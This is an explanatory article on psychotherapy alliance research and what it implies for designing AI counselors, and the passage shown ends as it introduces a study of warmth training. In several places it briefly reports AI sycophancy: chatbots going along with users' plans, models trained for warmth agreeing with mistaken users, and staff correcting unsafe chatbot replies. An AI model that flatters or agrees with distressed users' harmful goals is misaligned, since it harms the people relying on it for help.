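# What personality an AI counselor should have, according to research on the therapeutic alliance

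## What the therapeutic alliance is and how much the therapist matters

The therapeutic alliance is the working relationship between a therapist and a client. It consists of their agreement on the goals of treatment, their agreement on the tasks meant to achieve them, and the emotional bond between them. Researchers have measured the alliance since the 1970s and have compared it with treatment results in hundreds of studies.

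An AI counselor is any AI system that people use for emotional support or therapy-like help, whether its makers built it for that purpose or sell it as a general assistant. Its designers have to decide how warm it is, how readily it questions a user's beliefs and how it responds when the user is angry with it. Human therapists face the same choices, so psychologists' research on which therapists get better results is now relevant to software design. But designers control only the counselor's side of the conversation, so it matters how much of a good alliance comes from the therapist and how much comes from the client.

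### Goals, tasks and bond

The idea began in psychoanalysis, where Elizabeth Zetzel coined the term "therapeutic alliance" in 1956 for the client's ability to work with the analyst. In 1976 the psychologist Edward Bordin redefined it as a feature of every kind of therapy, with the three parts above. Bordin expected different therapies to make different demands on the relationship, so a good alliance may look different from one therapy to another.

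*The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a client with an anxiety disorder in the fifth session of cognitive behavioral therapy, which works on habits of thought and action. The client wants to get over some recent worries and expects the therapist, as the expert, to decide how to do that. The therapist welcomes the client's trust but asks that they first reach a shared understanding of the situation. The two share a goal, though a loosely defined one.

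The client's task is to keep a diary of situations and thoughts. The client calls it "damned silly stuff" and hard work, but offers to do it anyway in deference to the therapist. This is compliance with weak agreement on tasks. The therapist looks for a reason by asking whether the client's wife reads the diary. The client has thought of discussing it with her but is unsure. The bond is stronger than the agreement on tasks. The client can mock the homework to the therapist, laugh about it, and admit to being afraid of what an honest look at an earlier, wilder self might lead to.

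The therapist and client work out this agreement together. Flückiger and colleagues point out that the therapist does not have to accept the client's goals, and that a strong alliance often comes out of negotiation. By this definition, an AI counselor that went along with whatever its user proposed would not have a strong alliance, however pleasant the conversation. Flückiger and colleagues also note that no single reply counts as "the alliance". One exchange can strengthen or damage it, but it builds up over many. A designer can therefore influence whether an alliance develops only indirectly, by shaping the counselor's replies.

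The most used questionnaire for measuring the alliance is the Working Alliance Inventory (WAI), which has one form for clients and one for therapists. The full version has 12 items for each of Bordin's parts, each rated from 1 to 7. A 12-item short form, the WAI-SR, keeps four items for each part. *Therapist facilitative interpersonal skills and training status* (Anderson, Crowley and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial that used the full version. "We agree on what is important for me to work on" is an item about goals, and "I believe my therapist is genuinely concerned for my welfare" is about the bond. Items on tasks cover whether the client thinks they are working on the problem in the right way. The client with the diary would probably score high on bond and low on tasks, and the total score would not show the difference.

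The WAI is one of 39 alliance measures that Flückiger and colleagues counted in the research, and even the best-established ones share less than half of their variance. Studies of "the alliance" therefore measure overlapping but not identical things, with collaboration at the center. Some researchers have since given alliance questionnaires to users of AI systems, where a high score is harder to interpret.

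### How closely the alliance goes with results

Flückiger and colleagues pooled 295 independent samples of adults in face-to-face therapy, with more than 30,000 clients, from studies published between 1978 and 2017. The correlation between alliance and outcome was r = .278 (95% confidence interval .256 to .299), on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Only 2% of the samples showed a negative relation.

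The square of the correlation between alliance and outcome (.278² = .077) is the share of variance they have in common. Differences in alliance are therefore associated with about 8% of the variation in how well clients do. The other 92% reflects other factors, including how ill clients were at the start, what happened in their lives during therapy, and measurement error.

Eight percent is hard to picture, so statisticians often turn a correlation into a count. Suppose clients are divided into two equal groups, one with better alliances and one with worse, and "doing well" means doing better than the typical client. If alliance and outcome were unrelated, 50 in 100 clients in each group would do well. The usual conversion, the binomial effect size display, adds half the correlation to one group's rate and subtracts it from the other's, which gives roughly 64 in 100 for the group with better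 alliances and 36 in 100 for the other. This overstates the difference a little because it treats alliance and outcome as yes-or-no matters. If both are graded scores that follow a bell curve, the figures are about 59 and 41. Either difference is worth having, though many people with a poor alliance still do well.

The figure is similar across schools of therapy. After adjustment for other study features, it ranged from .20 in cognitive behavioral therapy to .28 in interpersonal therapy, and the differences were not statistically significant. It was lower for clients with substance use disorders (.14) and eating disorders (.15). Results varied between studies much more than chance would produce, so .278 is an average that a given service cannot count on.

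Flückiger and colleagues found that the alliance correlated with better results about as strongly in remote therapy as in person. The correlation was .275 across 23 samples, with 1,178 clients, of treatment by internet, e-mail, video or telephone. Many researchers had expected the alliance to matter less at a distance. This is the most interesting result for an AI counselor, but all of these studies predate chatbots built on large language models, so they cannot settle whether an alliance with such a system works the same way.

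### Whether the alliance causes the improvement

This correlation could exist even if the alliance had no effect. Clients who start to feel better may come to like their therapist and believe in the method. DeRubeis and Feeley raised this possibility in 1990, and it remains the main objection to the claim that the alliance causes improvement. People who readily trust others may also form good alliances and recover more easily. If explanations like these accounted for the whole correlation, raising an AI counselor's alliance scores would not help its users.

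The evidence on whether a good alliance improves outcomes is indirect, because no ethics board would let researchers assign distressed people to a deliberately bad therapeutic relationship. Flückiger and colleagues examined the 66 studies that reported the correlation between alliance and outcome both before and after adjusting for factors such as the client's initial severity and early progress. The correlation fell from .25 to .22, a drop that was not statistically significant. This suggests that early improvement doesn't fully explain the correlation, but the adjustments could only account for factors the original researchers measured.

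A better test follows the same people from session to session. Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, obtained data from 17 studies in nine countries, with 5,350 participants, and looked at the first seven sessions. They compared each client with that client's own average. Stable differences between people, such as a trusting temperament, then drop out of the calculation. In simplified form their model was:

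S(t+1) = b0 + b1 × A(t) + b2 × S(t) + error

A(t) is the client's alliance rating after session t, and S(t) and S(t+1) are the symptoms the client reported at the start of that session and the next. All scores are in units of the client's own variation over time. Because the equation includes S(t), b1 measures how much the alliance adds to the prediction of S(t+1) beyond current symptoms.

When a client rated the alliance one standard deviation better than usual, symptoms at the next session were about a fifteenth of a standard deviation lower than otherwise expected (b1 = −.065). The team also tested the reverse direction. When symptoms were one standard deviation worse than usual at the start of a session, the alliance rating at its end was .148 lower. Both results were statistically significant, so the alliance and symptoms seem to influence each other.

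The two effects can't be compared directly because they were measured over different lengths of time. Symptoms had about 50 minutes to affect the alliance rating, while the alliance's effect on symptoms was measured a week later, and effects usually fade with time. The estimates therefore don't show that symptoms affect the alliance twice as strongly as the alliance affects symptoms. The client also gave both ratings, so a good or bad mood could have influenced them together. The 2020 analysis by Flückiger and colleagues found that the alliance's link to later symptoms was stronger in clients whose alliances were good overall and weaker in clients with more severe symptoms, who may therefore benefit less from a slightly better session.

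Medical researchers can test the effect of warmth in true experiments, because a doctor can give the same pill or procedure warmly or coolly. *Healing in a Social Context* (Wampold, 2021) reviews several of these experiments. In one, patients with irritable bowel syndrome received sham acupuncture, with needles that never pierced the skin. After three weeks, 20% of patients with a businesslike practitioner reported moderate or substantial improvement, compared with 37% of those whose practitioner was warm and curious and began with a 45-minute conversation. Only 3% of patients who had just their usual care reported such improvement. The warm version also gave patients more of the practitioner's time, so warmth may not explain the whole difference.

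Wampold has long advocated the healing relationship and co-authored both Flückiger analyses, but the review also includes evidence of a smaller effect. A meta-analysis of 13 medical trials that varied the relationship found an average benefit of 0.11 standard deviations, while the alliance correlation is equivalent to 0.58 on the same scale. The comparison is rough because most of those trials had another purpose and results for physical illness may not carry over to depression. Still, the gap is a reason to doubt that a better manner would produce a benefit as large as the correlation implies. The alliance probably does improve outcomes, but by less than the correlation of .278 suggests.

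### How much comes from the therapist

An alliance rating reflects both the client and the therapist, because some clients and some therapists get on with almost anyone. Researchers can separate the two influences when each therapist in a study sees many clients. Differences between therapists' average ratings mostly reflect the therapists, while differences among one therapist's clients mostly reflect the clients. Researchers can then compare each set of differences with outcomes separately.

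Flückiger and colleagues cite a 2007 analysis of this kind by Baldwin, Wampold and Imel, along with a later meta-analysis, as evidence that the therapist accounts for a considerable part of the link between alliance and outcome. Wampold goes further, arguing that therapists who form better alliances across a variety of clients get better results, and that the therapist's contribution is the one that matters. This reading is encouraging for AI counselors because the useful part of the alliance would come from the counselor, which developers can design.

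Therapists also differ in their results, whatever their alliance ratings. Estimates of this therapist effect, summarized by Anderson and colleagues in the 2015 paper, range from 6% to 9% of the variance in outcome. *Therapist Effects* (Anderson, Ogles and colleagues, 2009) describes two re-analyses of the same American depression trial. One found significant differences between therapists and the other found none, partly because they treated extreme cases differently. Wampold reports that in the trial's medication arms, the psychiatrist a patient saw accounted for about 9% of the variance in outcome, compared with about 3% for whether the patient took the antidepressant or a placebo.

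### Testing therapists on difficult clients

If some therapists do better than others, watching them work doesn't clearly show what they do differently, because a therapist with easy clients will look skillful. Anderson's group avoided this problem with the Facilitative Interpersonal Skills (FIS) test, which presents every therapist with the same clients.

The researchers chose awkward moments from recordings of real therapy and had actors re-enact them on video. The videos show four clients. One is angry and tells the therapist, "You can't help me." Another is silent and withdrawn. The third is confused and gives way on everything, as if only the therapist's opinion counted. The fourth is controlling and blames other people, including the therapist. At a set point the video stops, and the therapist watching answers as if the client were in the room.

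Trained raters then score the answers. The current version, which Anderson, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Trait Empathy and State-Level Emotion*, describe, covers eight skills:

- verbal fluency
- emotional expression
- persuasiveness
- hopefulness
- warmth
- empathy
- the capacity to form a bond
- responsiveness to a rupture, which is a strain or breakdown in the alliance

Raters score each skill from 1 (a deficit) to 5 (the best use of it), starting at 3 and moving up or down. Different raters tend to agree. *Effects of deliberate practice and structured feedback in psychotherapy training (DeeP)*, the protocol for a training trial, cites a meta-analysis in which agreement was mostly between .80 and .95, where 1 would be perfect.

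In the 2009 study, Anderson and colleagues gave an earlier version to 25 therapists at a university counseling center, who had seen 1,141 clients between them. Before each session, clients filled in a 45-question distress scale, on which a change of 14 points counts as reliable improvement. They improved by about one point a session on average. The fastest therapist's clients improved by an estimated 1.29 points a session, which means about 11 sessions to reach reliable improvement. The slowest therapist's clients, if one outlier is excluded, improved by an estimated 0.67 points a session, which means about 21 sessions. Clients at the center came nine times on average. The outlier's 50 clients improved by only 0.27 points a session, and the researchers left that therapist out of the later analyses.

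Therapists with higher FIS scores, meaning they handled the recorded clients better, had clients who improved faster, with a correlation of .47. Sex, theoretical school and the share of working time spent on therapy did not predict results. Older therapists had better results, but they also tended to have higher FIS scores, and age no longer predicted results once the model included FIS scores. Therapists' ratings of their own social skills did not predict results either. Wampold adds that experience, ethnicity, profession and caseload size also do not distinguish more effective therapists from less effective ones.

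About 77% of the outcome data came from before the therapists took the test, so the study mostly compared their current skill with past results rather than future ones. Some therapists may have become more skillful because they had succeeded with clients.

Anderson and colleagues dealt with that problem in a 2015 trial by choosing the helpers first. They used a questionnaire and the FIS test to pick 23 of 56 doctoral students, all with either high or low interpersonal skills. Eleven were training in clinical psychology, and the other twelve came from fields such as biology, chemistry and history and had no clinical training. The researchers then randomly assigned distressed undergraduates to either seven sessions with a helper or a waiting list.

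Clients of the high-skill helpers improved more, and rated the alliance higher from the first session. Clients of the low-skill helpers did no better than people on the waiting list on five of seven outcome measures. Whether the helper had clinical training made a negligible difference to outcomes or the alliance.

This is the best evidence that the helper's manner affects outcomes, but the trial was small. Only 45 clients saw a helper, none of them had been looking for treatment, and the "trained" helpers were still students. The researchers could assign clients to more skilled helpers but could not assign the skill itself, and those helpers may have differed in other ways. When raters score the same skills in recordings of real sessions rather than in a standard test, the scores are not always linked to outcomes.

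The test also works in writing, which is how most people talk to an AI counselor. In the 2026 study, Anderson and colleagues had 96 students interested in the helping professions type their replies to the videos, and four raters agreed closely on the scores. *Automatic rating of therapist facilitative interpersonal skills in text* describes a version in which the clients write too. Therapists answer eight text messages, and raters also judge how well each reply suits the medium.

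The students in the typed study also rated their own performance nearly a full point higher than the raters did (3.71 against 2.74 out of 5), and the two sets of scores correlated at only .43. People are poor judges of their own skill with difficult clients. An AI counselor's description of its own manner deserves no more trust than the students' self-ratings. Designers would get better evidence from its answers to a fixed set of difficult users.

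### Dispositions in people and in language models

Evidence is mixed on whether ordinary training teaches these skills, according to a review titled *The specificity of psychotherapeutic competence* (Fiorentino Polipo, Springinsfeld and colleagues, 2026). One study found higher FIS scores in students further along in a clinical psychology program, but another that followed students over time found no such link. Short courses that target these skills do seem to improve them. The review also describes qualities like warmth and empathy as partly stable traits, which may be inborn or may form early in life.

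A disposition is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way across situations. The term can apply to a language model without implying that the model feels anything. One calm reply to an angry user is weak evidence of a disposition, but if the model stays calm with a hundred angry users who word their anger differently, calmness under attack is one of its dispositions. A model's persona is the whole set of dispositions it shows its user, including its warmth and its readiness to challenge.

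A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, after which it can imitate almost any manner, including cruel ones. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples or rewards, to make some of those manners much more likely than others. Fine-tuning changes the model's internal numbers, so it affects every conversation. The system prompt, by contrast, is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, and the company that runs the service can rewrite it in an afternoon. Two products that run on the same model can have quite different personas because their system prompts differ.

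A clinic that wants warmer therapists has to find them or spend years training them, and each therapist sees a few dozen people at a time. The maker of an AI counselor chooses one persona and gives it to every user. The therapist whose clients barely improved had 50 clients in the data, but a persona with the same weakness could reach millions of people.

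## Choosing what an AI counselor should be judged by

A team that has built two versions of an AI counselor needs a measure of success to choose between them. Researchers have mostly used four: the alliance score, the change in users' symptoms, engagement (how much people use the tool) and harm. The choice of measure has lasting effects because the team will keep the version that scores better, change it and compare again. After several rounds, the persona will have moved toward whatever scores well on that measure.

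### What the randomized trials found

Change in symptoms is the most direct measure, but it means little without a comparison group. People tend to look for help when they feel worst, so many would feel better a month later even without counseling.

Heinz and colleagues dealt with this by using a waiting list in their trial of Therabot, published in NEJM AI in 2025. Therabot is a chatbot built on a language model that its developers fine-tuned on expert-curated mental health dialogues. The National Elf Service, a website that reviews mental health research, describes the design in its commentary *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. The 210 participants had depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to Therabot, with daily reminders to use it for four weeks, and the other 104 to the waiting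 list.

Therabot users improved by 6.13 points in four weeks on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. People on the waiting list, who had no chatbot, improved by 2.63 points, more than 40% as much. The difference between the groups was 3.5 points at four weeks and 3.7 at eight. Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot, by about 0.8 standard deviations at four weeks. Users rated their alliance with Therabot about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a human therapist.

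Participants knew which group they were in, so hope in one group and disappointment in the other may account for part of the difference. About 27% were also receiving other treatment. The trial tested Therabot under human supervision. Trained staff read its replies after it sent them, and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply.

The larger trial, published in JAMA Network Open in April 2026, also tested a human treatment. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to one of three groups for 12 weeks. Of these, 336 used Kai, an AI counselor that works through ordinary messaging apps, 331 attended group therapy, and 328 were put on a waiting list. At the end, the Kai group scored 2.17 points lower on anxiety than the therapy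 group and 2.15 points lower than the waiting-list group, on a scale from 0 to 21. On depression, it scored 1.99 points lower than the waiting-list group. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups.

The two anxiety figures are almost the same because group therapy did no better than waiting (Dolan, 2026, *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*). Kai outperformed a human treatment that did not reduce anxiety in this trial, which is weak evidence that it would outperform a good therapist.

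The result looks much larger when measured by how many students fell below the clinical cutoff for anxiety. Among students who began above it, 57.9% of Kai users ended below it, compared with 14.4% in group therapy and 9.8% on the waiting list, according to HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*. When many people start just above a cutoff, a drop of two points can move a lot of them below it, so a designer should look at the average difference as well as the percentage.

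Students reported all the outcomes themselves, and Shoshani is chief psychologist at Kai.ai, which makes the product. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports that about 35% of each group had dropped out by the follow-up three months later, so the evidence that the benefits lasted is weaker than the evidence for the result at 12 weeks.

Later reports are less encouraging. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a year's access to a generative AI chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) also reports no benefit for this group. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a review of trials that found a modest reduction in depressive symptoms, but the trials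 were too weak to show whether the technology itself caused it.

Some AI counselors probably relieve mild or moderate distress over a few weeks, compared with no help. But neither the Therabot trial nor the Kai trial compared different personas, so a designer cannot tell from them whether a warmer or more challenging version would have done better.

### Whether a better alliance explains the benefit

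Shoshani and colleagues also looked at why some students benefited more than others, using a structural equation model, which estimates several linked regressions at once. Students who perceived the alliance as one standard deviation stronger had, on average, 0.31 standard deviations more engagement and 0.58 standard deviations more improvement in symptoms. Shoshani told HCPLive that alliance predicted engagement, which in turn predicted improvement.

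That chain may not be causal, so a designer who raises the alliance score can't assume that symptoms will fall. The researchers randomly assigned students to Kai, not to a good or bad alliance with it, so the doubts about human therapy also apply here. Early improvement may have raised the alliance ratings, and the same students supplied both the alliance and the symptom scores. The figure of 0.58 is about twice the correlation in human therapy. The two statistics are not strictly comparable, but a gap this large is a reason for suspicion.

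Measuring the alliance before the improvement would give better evidence, as in a study of Ash, a language model that the company Slingshot AI trained on mental health transcripts. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety. Users who rated the alliance higher in week 2 had fewer symptoms in week 6. The study's statistical models explained 9% of the variance in depression and 11% in anxiety, close to the 8% in human therapy. However, people who had already started to improve by week 2 could still have produced the link.

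### What self-selection does to alliance scores

Most alliance scores for AI counselors come from people who chose to use them. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2025), in *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance*, surveyed 527 people who had seen advertisements on social media and Google and signed up for Clare, an AI counselor they could phone or text. After three to five days, users filled in the WAI-SR with "Clare" in place of "therapist". Their average score was 3.76 on a scale from 1 to 5, which the researchers described as a strong alliance, comparable with outpatient therapy.

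That average comes from the 348 people who went on to use Clare. Anyone who disliked the idea of talking to a machine had probably ignored the advertisement, and a third of those who completed the first survey dropped out before the alliance questionnaire. The average therefore describes people who wanted an AI counselor and gave it a chance, and clinics can't use it to predict what would happen if they offered Clare to everyone on their waiting lists.

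Lonelier users also rated the alliance higher (r = .25), as did users with more anxiety and depression (r = .37). A product that attracts lonelier users could therefore score higher without being any better.

Users who stayed with Clare had rated their early alliance lower, on average, than those who left. *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance* (Schäfer, Krause and Köhler, 2026), a follow-up of the same people, found that only 53 of the 348 were still using Clare and answering questionnaires at four weeks, and only 21 at eight weeks. The 53 had given an average early rating of 3.20, and the 21 had given 2.91. By calculation, the 295 who had gone by week 4 had given an average of about 3.86.

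Distress may explain this, since more distressed users gave higher ratings and were also more likely to leave. Among the 53 who stayed, those who sent more messages tended to rate the alliance lower (correlations between −.28 and −.36). *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a survey of chatbot users, instead found that people with higher alliance scores tended to use chatbots more often (ρ = .26). Evidently, neither engagement nor alliance can be used as a measure of the other.

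Ash's users rated the alliance even higher, with an average of 3.96 in week 6. Hull and colleagues included only people who had completed at least one follow-up questionnaire, so the results leave out those who tried Ash and left at once. The study had no control group, and three of its five authors are current or former employees of the company. Even in this favorable sample, the researchers classed 57% of users as non-responding, so most users got little better despite the high average alliance.

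Studies of earlier chatbots had the same weakness. *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, by Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021), based its claim about the chatbot Woebot on people who had sought it out. *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, by Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022), found that users' average alliance score rose over three days. But 1,205 people answered the first time and only 226 the second, so some of the rise may have come from less satisfied users dropping out.

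Random assignment solves only part of this problem. Therabot's researchers also recruited through advertisements, but they then randomly chose who got the chatbot. This made the comparison fair for the kind of person who answers such an advertisement, though the result may not hold for other people.

### Whether the WAI measures an alliance with a machine

Researchers usually adapt an alliance questionnaire by replacing "therapist" with "app" or the product's name, which can produce strange items. *Conceptual Invariance, Trajectories, and Outcome Associations of Working Alliance* gives the example "the program seems bored or impatient with me", adapted from one such questionnaire. The study itself used a different questionnaire and kept only four of its 12 items, the ones that experts and users had judged relevant to internet programs.

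The WAI's goal and task items are harder to apply to an AI counselor. *Effectiveness of a Web-based and Mobile Therapy Chatbot*, a trial of the Polish chatbot Fido, describes these items as less relevant because users chose their own goals and tasks as they went along. It reports the bond score separately. For internet programs in which a human also supports the client, *The Association of Therapeutic Alliance With Long-Term Outcome* uses a version of the WAI with one part on the bond with the human supporter and another on agreement with the program's goals and tasks. A single total would hide any difference between the client's ratings of the supporter and of the program.

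To compare an AI counselor's score with a therapist's, researchers need to show that the items work the same way for both. Statisticians call this measurement invariance. In simplified form, each item follows an equation:

rating = a + b × alliance + error

Here b is how strongly the item reflects the alliance, and a is the level of the ratings when the alliance is held constant. Both should be the same for people and machines. Suppose users rate a program half a point higher than a therapist on every item because it writes fluently, even though they agree with it no more about what to work on. Then a is half a point higher for the program, and its score of 3.9 reflects the same alliance as a therapist's 3.4. The Clare and Ash papers compare a chatbot's average with published figures for human therapy, but this comparison cannot detect such a difference in a.

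The questionnaire has not been well validated with human therapists either. *Persistence of measurement problems in psychological research* describes a review by Paap and colleagues of 66 studies of the WAI, most of which lacked adequate evidence about how well it measures the alliance.

Some critics think that alliance scales should not be used for current AI systems. Cadena, Walther and Brünahl (2026), in *From Alliance to Nexus*, argue that agreement on goals means something only if disagreement was possible. In their view, a program that accepts any goal its user names is mirroring the user, and a user who follows its suggestions is merely complying. They would first classify how a system interacts with people, and use an alliance scale only if the system challenges users, repairs ruptures and renegotiates goals, which they believe no current system does.

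But a program can negotiate without having goals of its own. Bordin defines the goals as those of the client's treatment, and a program can question them or propose others. Designers can test whether it does so by simulating a user whose goal it should not accept, such as an underweight person who wants help losing weight. The objection is sound for a product that agrees to everything, but an alliance may still be possible with other products. The claim about current systems also relies partly on 2024 comparisons of chatbots with therapists, which used much older models.

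Users may also be rating something other than the relationship. Schäfer and colleagues warn in the 2026 follow-up that the scores may reflect expectations, satisfaction or a tendency to treat the program as a person. The scores may also reflect availability, since an AI counselor answers at any hour. Availability matters less when a team compares two versions of its own product, because both are always available. But differences in fluency or flattery would still affect the scores, and users tend to prefer replies that agree with them.

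The best reply to these doubts is that the scores predict outcomes, which makes them useful whatever they measure. If a low rating in week 2 identifies users who will still be depressed in week 6, the service can offer those users something else. But a score that identifies users at risk can still be a bad way to choose a persona.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical trial with made-up numbers, a company randomly assigns 600 adults with moderate depression to bot A, bot B or a self-help website, 200 to each. Bot A comforts people and goes along with their plans. Bot B is friendly too, but asks them to try things they have been avoiding.

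| Measure | Bot A | Bot B | Website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance in week 2 (WAI-SR, 1 to 5) | 4.2 | 3.7 | not measured |
| Messages per week | 90 | 40 | not measured |
| Depression at the start (PHQ-9) | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Depression at 4 weeks | 10.5 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Depression at 6 months | 12.0 | 9.0 | 12.0 |
| Users whose depression worsened by 5 points or more at 6 months | 24 of 200 | 10 of 200 | 16 of 200 |

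Bot A does better than bot B on alliance and engagement, and slightly better on symptoms at four weeks. After six months, bot A's users are no better off than people who had only the website, while bot B's users are three points better. A company that chose by alliance would release bot A, which gave no lasting benefit.

A dissatisfied user of bot B can do better than an enthusiastic user of bot A even if, as the company might object, the alliance predicts improvement in its own data. Suppose that for both bots, each extra point of alliance goes with 1.5 points less depression at six months. A user who rates bot A at 4.7, half a point above its average, can then expect to end with a depression score of 11.25, while a user who rates bot B at 3.2, half a point below its average, can expect 9.75.

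The two results are compatible because the correlation compares people who used the same bot, while the company has to compare two bots. The behavior that makes bot A pleasant may be the reason its users stop improving, and a correlation among only bot A's users could not show that.

### Using the measures together

Judging the bots by users' depression at six months would have led to the right choice. A sound comparison would therefore use symptoms and everyday functioning, measured some months after the start, as its main outcomes. It would count everyone assigned to each version, including people who stopped using it, because otherwise a version could look better simply because the people it failed had quit. A clinician who does not know which version a person used should rate at least some of the outcomes, so that users' liking for the bot doesn't affect every score.

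Any version of an AI counselor must stay within a set limit on harm, however well it does on average. Researchers still know little about how often harm occurs. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review of 119 papers that listed 22 types of harm from language-model chatbots but could not establish how common problems such as sycophancy are. Designers therefore have to look for harm by counting users who get worse and having clinicians read a sample of conversations.

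The sample has to be large enough to reveal rare failures. In the Ash study, clinicians checked 1,200 randomly chosen sessions for crisis messages that the automatic filter had missed, and found none. When a check of n cases finds nothing, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Here that is 1 in 400, or about 19 of the study's 7,493 sessions, compared with the 76 that the filter caught. Similarly, a trial large enough to detect a benefit is often too small to rule out harm. In the invented trial, the difference between 24 and 16 people getting worse could easily be chance.

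The alliance score can still help the team find out why a version fails, especially if they look at its three parts separately. If users score high on bond and low on tasks, as the client with the diary probably would, the team might change how the counselor explains its exercises and keep its warmth the same. Engagement shows whether people used the tool enough for it to have any effect. More use than that is not a goal and can be a warning sign.

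It also helps to ask what users do outside the conversation. Dolan reports that Kai's users became less likely to say they would seek traditional therapy. Some may have felt well enough not to need it, while others may have put off treatment they did need. A follow-up question about symptoms and care could distinguish the two groups, which an alliance score or message count could not.

A full comparison of versions takes months, while alliance scores arrive within days, so a team can use alliance scores to spot problems in early drafts and save the full comparison for versions it might release. The full comparison needs a manageable number of people. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16/d² people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations. That is 64 people per version for a difference of 0.5 and 400 for a difference of 0.2, before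 allowing for dropouts.

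## Deciding how warm it should be

Warmth means expressed care, acceptance and understanding of the person. It is probably the first trait a team would vary between two versions of an AI counselor. Clients like warm therapists and tend to do better with them. But training a language model to sound warm can lead it to make more factual mistakes and agree more often with users who are wrong. A designer needs to know how strong the case for warmth is and whether these problems can be avoided.

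### Warmth in human therapy

Psychologists usually study warmth through three qualities that Carl Rogers, the founder of person-centered therapy, described in 1957. Empathy means understanding the client's thoughts and feelings from the client's point of view. Positive regard means valuing the client as a person and showing it. Genuineness, or congruence, means that what therapists say matches who they are.

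*Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) pooled 82 samples with 6,138 clients and found a correlation of .28 between empathy and outcome (95% confidence interval .23 to .33). This is the same as the correlation for the alliance, though the empathy results varied considerably between studies. Farber, Suzuki and Lynch also found a figure of .28 for positive regard, from 64 studies with 3,528 clients. Summaries of their work don't make clear whether this is a correlation or a difference in standard deviations. If it is a difference in standard deviations, the link would be about half as strong. For genuineness, Kolden and colleagues found a correlation of .23 in 21 studies with 1,192 clients. Nearly all of those studies found a link in the same direction, according to Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Fundamental rule for therapists* (2019).

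A designer can't add up these links with outcome, because they overlap with each other and with the alliance's own link to outcome. *Therapeutic alliance, empathy, and genuineness in individual adult psychotherapy* (2018), a meta-analysis of 53 studies, found that alliance ratings correlated .50 with perceived empathy and .59 with perceived genuineness. When one person rates all of these qualities, the ratings may largely reflect a single good impression of the therapist.

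Ratings of how empathic a therapist seemed also predicted outcome better than tests of how accurately the therapist understood the client. Perhaps clients improve because they feel understood, but early improvement could also raise these ratings, just as it could raise alliance ratings.

Empathic phrases do not seem to help by themselves. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) pooled 43 samples with 2,710 clients. An empathic reflection is a reply meant to show the client that the therapist has understood, often by restating what the client said. Whether or how often therapists used reflections had almost no relation to how well therapy went (r = .02). The studies counted good and bad reflections alike, so skillful ones may still help.

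The 2023 paper includes two moments from one client's therapy that show the difference. Late in treatment the client, Paula, described standing up for herself and worried about becoming too aggressive. The therapist summed this up as finding a healthy balance, and Paula agreed warmly. In an earlier session, the therapist had guessed wrongly why she felt like a failure. Paula fell silent, sighed, waited almost nine seconds and said no.

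Elliott and colleagues advise therapists to be more tentative the further a reflection goes beyond what the client has said, and to correct it if the client hesitates. An AI counselor that works in text cannot hear hesitation, so it has to word its reflections in a way that leaves room for correction. It can also easily open every reply with a reflection, but this research gives no reason to think that would help anyone.

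### Comparing therapist styles directly

The correlations come from real therapy, where researchers cannot easily vary warmth on its own. Moors and Zech (2017), in *The Effects of Psychotherapist's and Clients' Interpersonal Behaviors*, varied it in a laboratory. They asked 75 adults, mostly students, to imagine seeking help after a romantic break-up. Each participant then watched five six-minute sessions, filmed from the client's point of view and projected so that the therapist appeared life-size.

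The same actor played the therapist in every version, and the client's lines stayed the same. The warm therapist smiled and put the client's feelings into words. The cold one took notes and said little. The dominant one leaned forward and gave explanations and recommendations, while the submissive one spoke quietly, seemed unsure and fidgeted with a pen. A neutral version mixed all four styles.

Participants preferred the warm therapist to the cold one by about one standard deviation, and the dominant therapist to the submissive one by about half a standard deviation. When asked whether they would come back, on a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the warm therapist 3.75, the dominant one 2.89, the neutral one 2.44, the cold one 1.97 and the submissive one 1.92. Even participants who described themselves as cold preferred the warm therapist, but those who described themselves as dominant liked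 the dominant therapist about as much as the warm one.

Participants were no more satisfied with the submissive therapist than with the cold one, even though they rated his warmth at 7.48, close to the warm therapist's 8.49 and far above the cold therapist's 2.81. His kind manner did not make up for how unsure he seemed, so an AI counselor that is gentle but never offers an explanation or a suggestion could disappoint people in the same way.

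But Moors and Zech measured satisfaction, not whether any style helped, and their participants were imagining their distress and could not answer the therapist. They also did not include a therapist who agreed with everything the client said, who might have scored well. Because they compared a warm therapist with a cold one, a designer can learn little from the study about whether a warm counselor should be warmer still. That is the more practical question for a language model, since most current models are already friendly.

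### What warmth training did to five language models

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Nature, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested the effects of making models warmer.

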